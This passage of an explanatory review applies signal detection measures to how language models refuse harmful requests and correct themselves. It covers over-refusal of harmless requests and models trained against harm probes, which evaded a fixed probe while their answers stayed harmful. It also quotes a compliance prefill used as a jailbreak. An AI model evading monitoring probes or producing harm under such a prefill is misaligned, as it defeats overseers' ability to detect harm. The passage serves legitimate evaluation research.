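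The pattern across models is better evidence that prompts mainly move the threshold. All 13 models refused more readily under the prompts that stressed refusing than under those that stressed answering, but d' was higher for some models and lower for others.

The evidence about the most capable models is limited. Ten open models received 850 requests, but GPT-6-Astra, Claude-Opus-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro received only 28 to 30 each. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the prompt again had a larger effect on the criterion (0.215) than on sensitivity (0.060). Only eight of those requests were unsafe, so refusing one more or one fewer of them under a given prompt changed a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points.

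The definition of a refusal may also have affected the results. Questions back to the user, which made up about a third of all responses, counted as non-refusals, so a model that asked about a harmful request instead of refusing it scored a miss. Tests of self-correction have the same problem when a model changes direction silently. An instruction to be open about mistakes could lead the model to make these corrections explicit without changing what it detects.

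### A blank image

An input unrelated to harm can also move the threshold. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, none of which mentioned an image. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in total.

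The image clearly shifted the criterion in 17 settings, making the model refuse more in ten and less in seven. In the 14 settings where refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both clearly changed, they moved in the same direction. The table shows four examples. As elsewhere, a fall in c means the model refuses more readily.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Change in c | Change in d' |
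|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | −0.73 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | +0.85 | +0.01 |
| Pixtral 12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% | +0.29 | −0.75 |

In Gemma and LLaVA, almost all of the change was a moved threshold. Pixtral refused half as many harmful requests as before but about the same number of harmless ones, so its refusals separated the two much less well. Zhang, Feng and colleagues list it among the models with a looser threshold, but a looser threshold alone doesn't explain this change. Across all 22 settings, d' clearly fell in eight and clearly rose in three.

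Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image. In 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers could make this comparison, neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the shift, so added length usually doesn't explain the shift.

The image seems to act close to the decision to refuse. When it came after the request, it couldn't change the activations at the request itself, but refusals still changed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers took the average change that the image caused in the activations at the last token before the answer and added it to requests without an image. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 44 to 65 out of 100, while a random change of the same size resulted in 39. However, the model could also be reassessing the request at that last token.

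These results concern requests, but the precaution applies to any before-and-after test. If the tester runs the new version of a model with a longer prompt or an attached file, they should run the old version with the same additions.

### Evidence scored by a rule

Most tests label each item only as harmful or harmless. As the comparison of blatant and subtle harm showed, the same model can have different values of c on two such tests even if its threshold doesn't move.

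*Sensitivity or Criterion?* avoids this with a graded scale of evidence, in a test of decisions to act rather than of harm. Each question describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. A rule then calculates how much closer to normal the tool would bring the situation:

score = |v| − |v + m|

Here v is the distance from normal and m is the change the tool makes. A very dry room has a v of −2 and a humidifier has an m of 2, which gives a score of 2.

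| | Humidifier | Industrial dehumidifier |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room | +2, wise | −3, unwise |
| Dangerously wet room | −2, unwise | +3, wise |

Using the same tool is wise in one room and unwise in the other, so a model can't succeed by reacting to the tool alone. The researchers plotted how often each of 44 open models answered "yes" at each score and fitted an S-shaped curve. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity, and the score where it crosses 50% is the criterion. A score of zero means the same thing for every model. Of the 21 models without reasoning whose criterion could be estimated well, 18 needed a score above zero before they would act.

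The scale gave limited information because the models responded mainly to whether the evidence was favorable and hardly at all to how favorable it was. Their "yes" rates jumped between −1 and 0 and were flat on either side. As a result, the ordinary c and d' predicted the fitted criterion almost perfectly (r = 0.999). In 9 of the 21 models, the "yes" rate never reached 50%, so their crossing points are extrapolations.

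Part of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, four of the 16 models they tested had a criterion close to zero.

#### Moving the criterion and raising sensitivity

The researchers then tried to change the criterion alone. They found a direction in the activations that separated a model's "yes" answers from its "no" answers, and added it to the activations as the model ran. On a separate test of when to call a software tool, Mistral-Small-24B called the tool in 55% of cases, up from 37%, and the criterion, c, fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Its accuracy fell by three percentage points.

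To make the shift permanent, they used distillation, training four models to imitate copies of themselves with the direction added. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers. Each cell gives sensitivity, then the criterion.

| Model | Before | After distillation | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, +2.33 | 0.55, −2.11 | 1.09, −0.02 |
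| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, +1.88 | 0.73, +0.86 | 1.22, +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36, +2.17 | 0.35, +0.30 | 1.56, −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59, +3.47 | 0.42, +0.19 | 1.16, +0.08 |

Distillation moved the criterion but did not significantly change sensitivity, partly because the researchers chose strengths for the added direction that kept sensitivity close to its original value. They could rule out a change in sensitivity larger than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but not for the other two models.

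Training on correct answers raised sensitivity in all four models and brought the criterion close to zero. On other benchmarks, its effects were inconsistent and similar in size to those of training on shuffled answers. The criterion shift from distillation carried over to all six other benchmarks. A developer who trains a model to correct wrong doses should therefore check whether the model also detects other harms better, since only the greater readiness to correct may have spread.

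Laubrock found that training on correct labels can make some judgements worse. One base model received 2,000 correctly labelled examples of news texts by people and by AI, mixed into ordinary training data. It became better at recognising AI authorship in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it now tended to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Moving a threshold can't reverse a ranking, so the model's sensitivity on chat messages had become negative.

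The usual training that turns a base model into an assistant also changed sensitivity in Laubrock's tests. On judgements of authorship, d' fell by 0.34 on average, although probes still separated the two kinds of text well. On negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", training corrected the answers of several models that had judged them poorly, although probes could already detect from the models' activations whether the statements were true. A change in d' can therefore come from how a model uses its evidence, and a tester needs probe readings from both versions to tell whether it does. These judgements were about texts in the prompt and did not concern harm.

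#### What a scale for harm would need

Drug doses are easy to score by rule. For a healthy adult taking paracetamol, the score could be the daily amount an answer allows, in grams, minus the 4 g limit. An answer allowing three 1 g tablets a day would score −1, and one allowing five would score +1. Eight tablets a day would score +4 at 1 g each but 0 at 500 mg each. A tester could then report the overdose at which a model corrects itself half the time, and whether a new version corrects smaller overdoses.

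Such a scale measures severity, so the tester would still need separate ratings of salience. With several small steps on both sides of zero, the tester could see whether the model reacts to the size of an overdose or only to whether there is one.

The harm in insults and bad legal advice has no natural unit, so ratings are the obvious substitute. But levels such as Gondil's five only rank harm, and the step from level 2 to level 3 may be larger than the step from level 3 to level 4. Gondil also took the most harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, so a model could have reacted partly to that dataset's style.

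The results from any harm scale should also hold up when raters disagree about the scores. The researchers behind FLIPACT, the test that uses the tool questions, had another model re-rate the strength of 150 tools, and it matched the original rating exactly for only two thirds of them. They then altered the ratings at random to a similar extent, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. A tester could likewise alter harm scores at random by about as much as two doctors' ratings differ.

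### Training that disables the probe

Probe readings help explain a change only if the probe still works afterwards. If a developer trains the model to get lower harm scores from a probe, the model can lower those scores without becoming less harmful.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports an experiment with two models that readily complied with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. At each step, the models wrote answers, a probe scored their activations, and training pushed the scores towards harmless. A penalty for drifting from the original model protected its general abilities. The study measured how harmful the models' own answers were, but not whether the models corrected them partway through.

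When the probe stayed fixed, its training objective was soon fully satisfied, but the answers remained harmful, with average scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless text had both shifted in the same direction, past the probe's boundary, but remained separable. This had the same effect as raising the probe's threshold until it flagged nothing, so someone who relied on the old probe would have concluded that the harm was gone.

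The researchers then kept updating the probe on the model's current activations during training. The probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees, and the model's answers became much less harmful. New probes trained on the finished models still separated harmful from harmless text, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. These AUCs correspond to a d' of about 1.5 to 1.8, compared with 1.7 before.

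These AUCs come mainly from answers in an existing dataset. They show that the activations still carry information about harm in such text, but a new probe might do worse on the rarer harmful answers that the trained model writes itself.

The training also improved resistance when the researchers started the model's answer with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide:". This is the closest the study comes to a test of self-correction, although the words they supplied express agreement to a request and aren't themselves harmful.

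Some of the less harmful answers were still poor. The trained models almost never refused openly. In one example, Llama answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers were garbled, particularly from Mistral. Both kinds of answer would count as successes if they were scored only for harmfulness.

After training that involved a probe, a tester should compare the old probe's scores, the AUC of a newly trained probe, and the harmfulness of the answers, as judged from the text, with those from before the training. If only the old probe's scores have fallen, the model's activations have changed so that the old probe no longer detects the harm. The tester should also read some of the corrections, because a model that breaks off a dangerous dosing instruction and continues in nonsense has stopped the harm but hasn't given the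 user the right dose.
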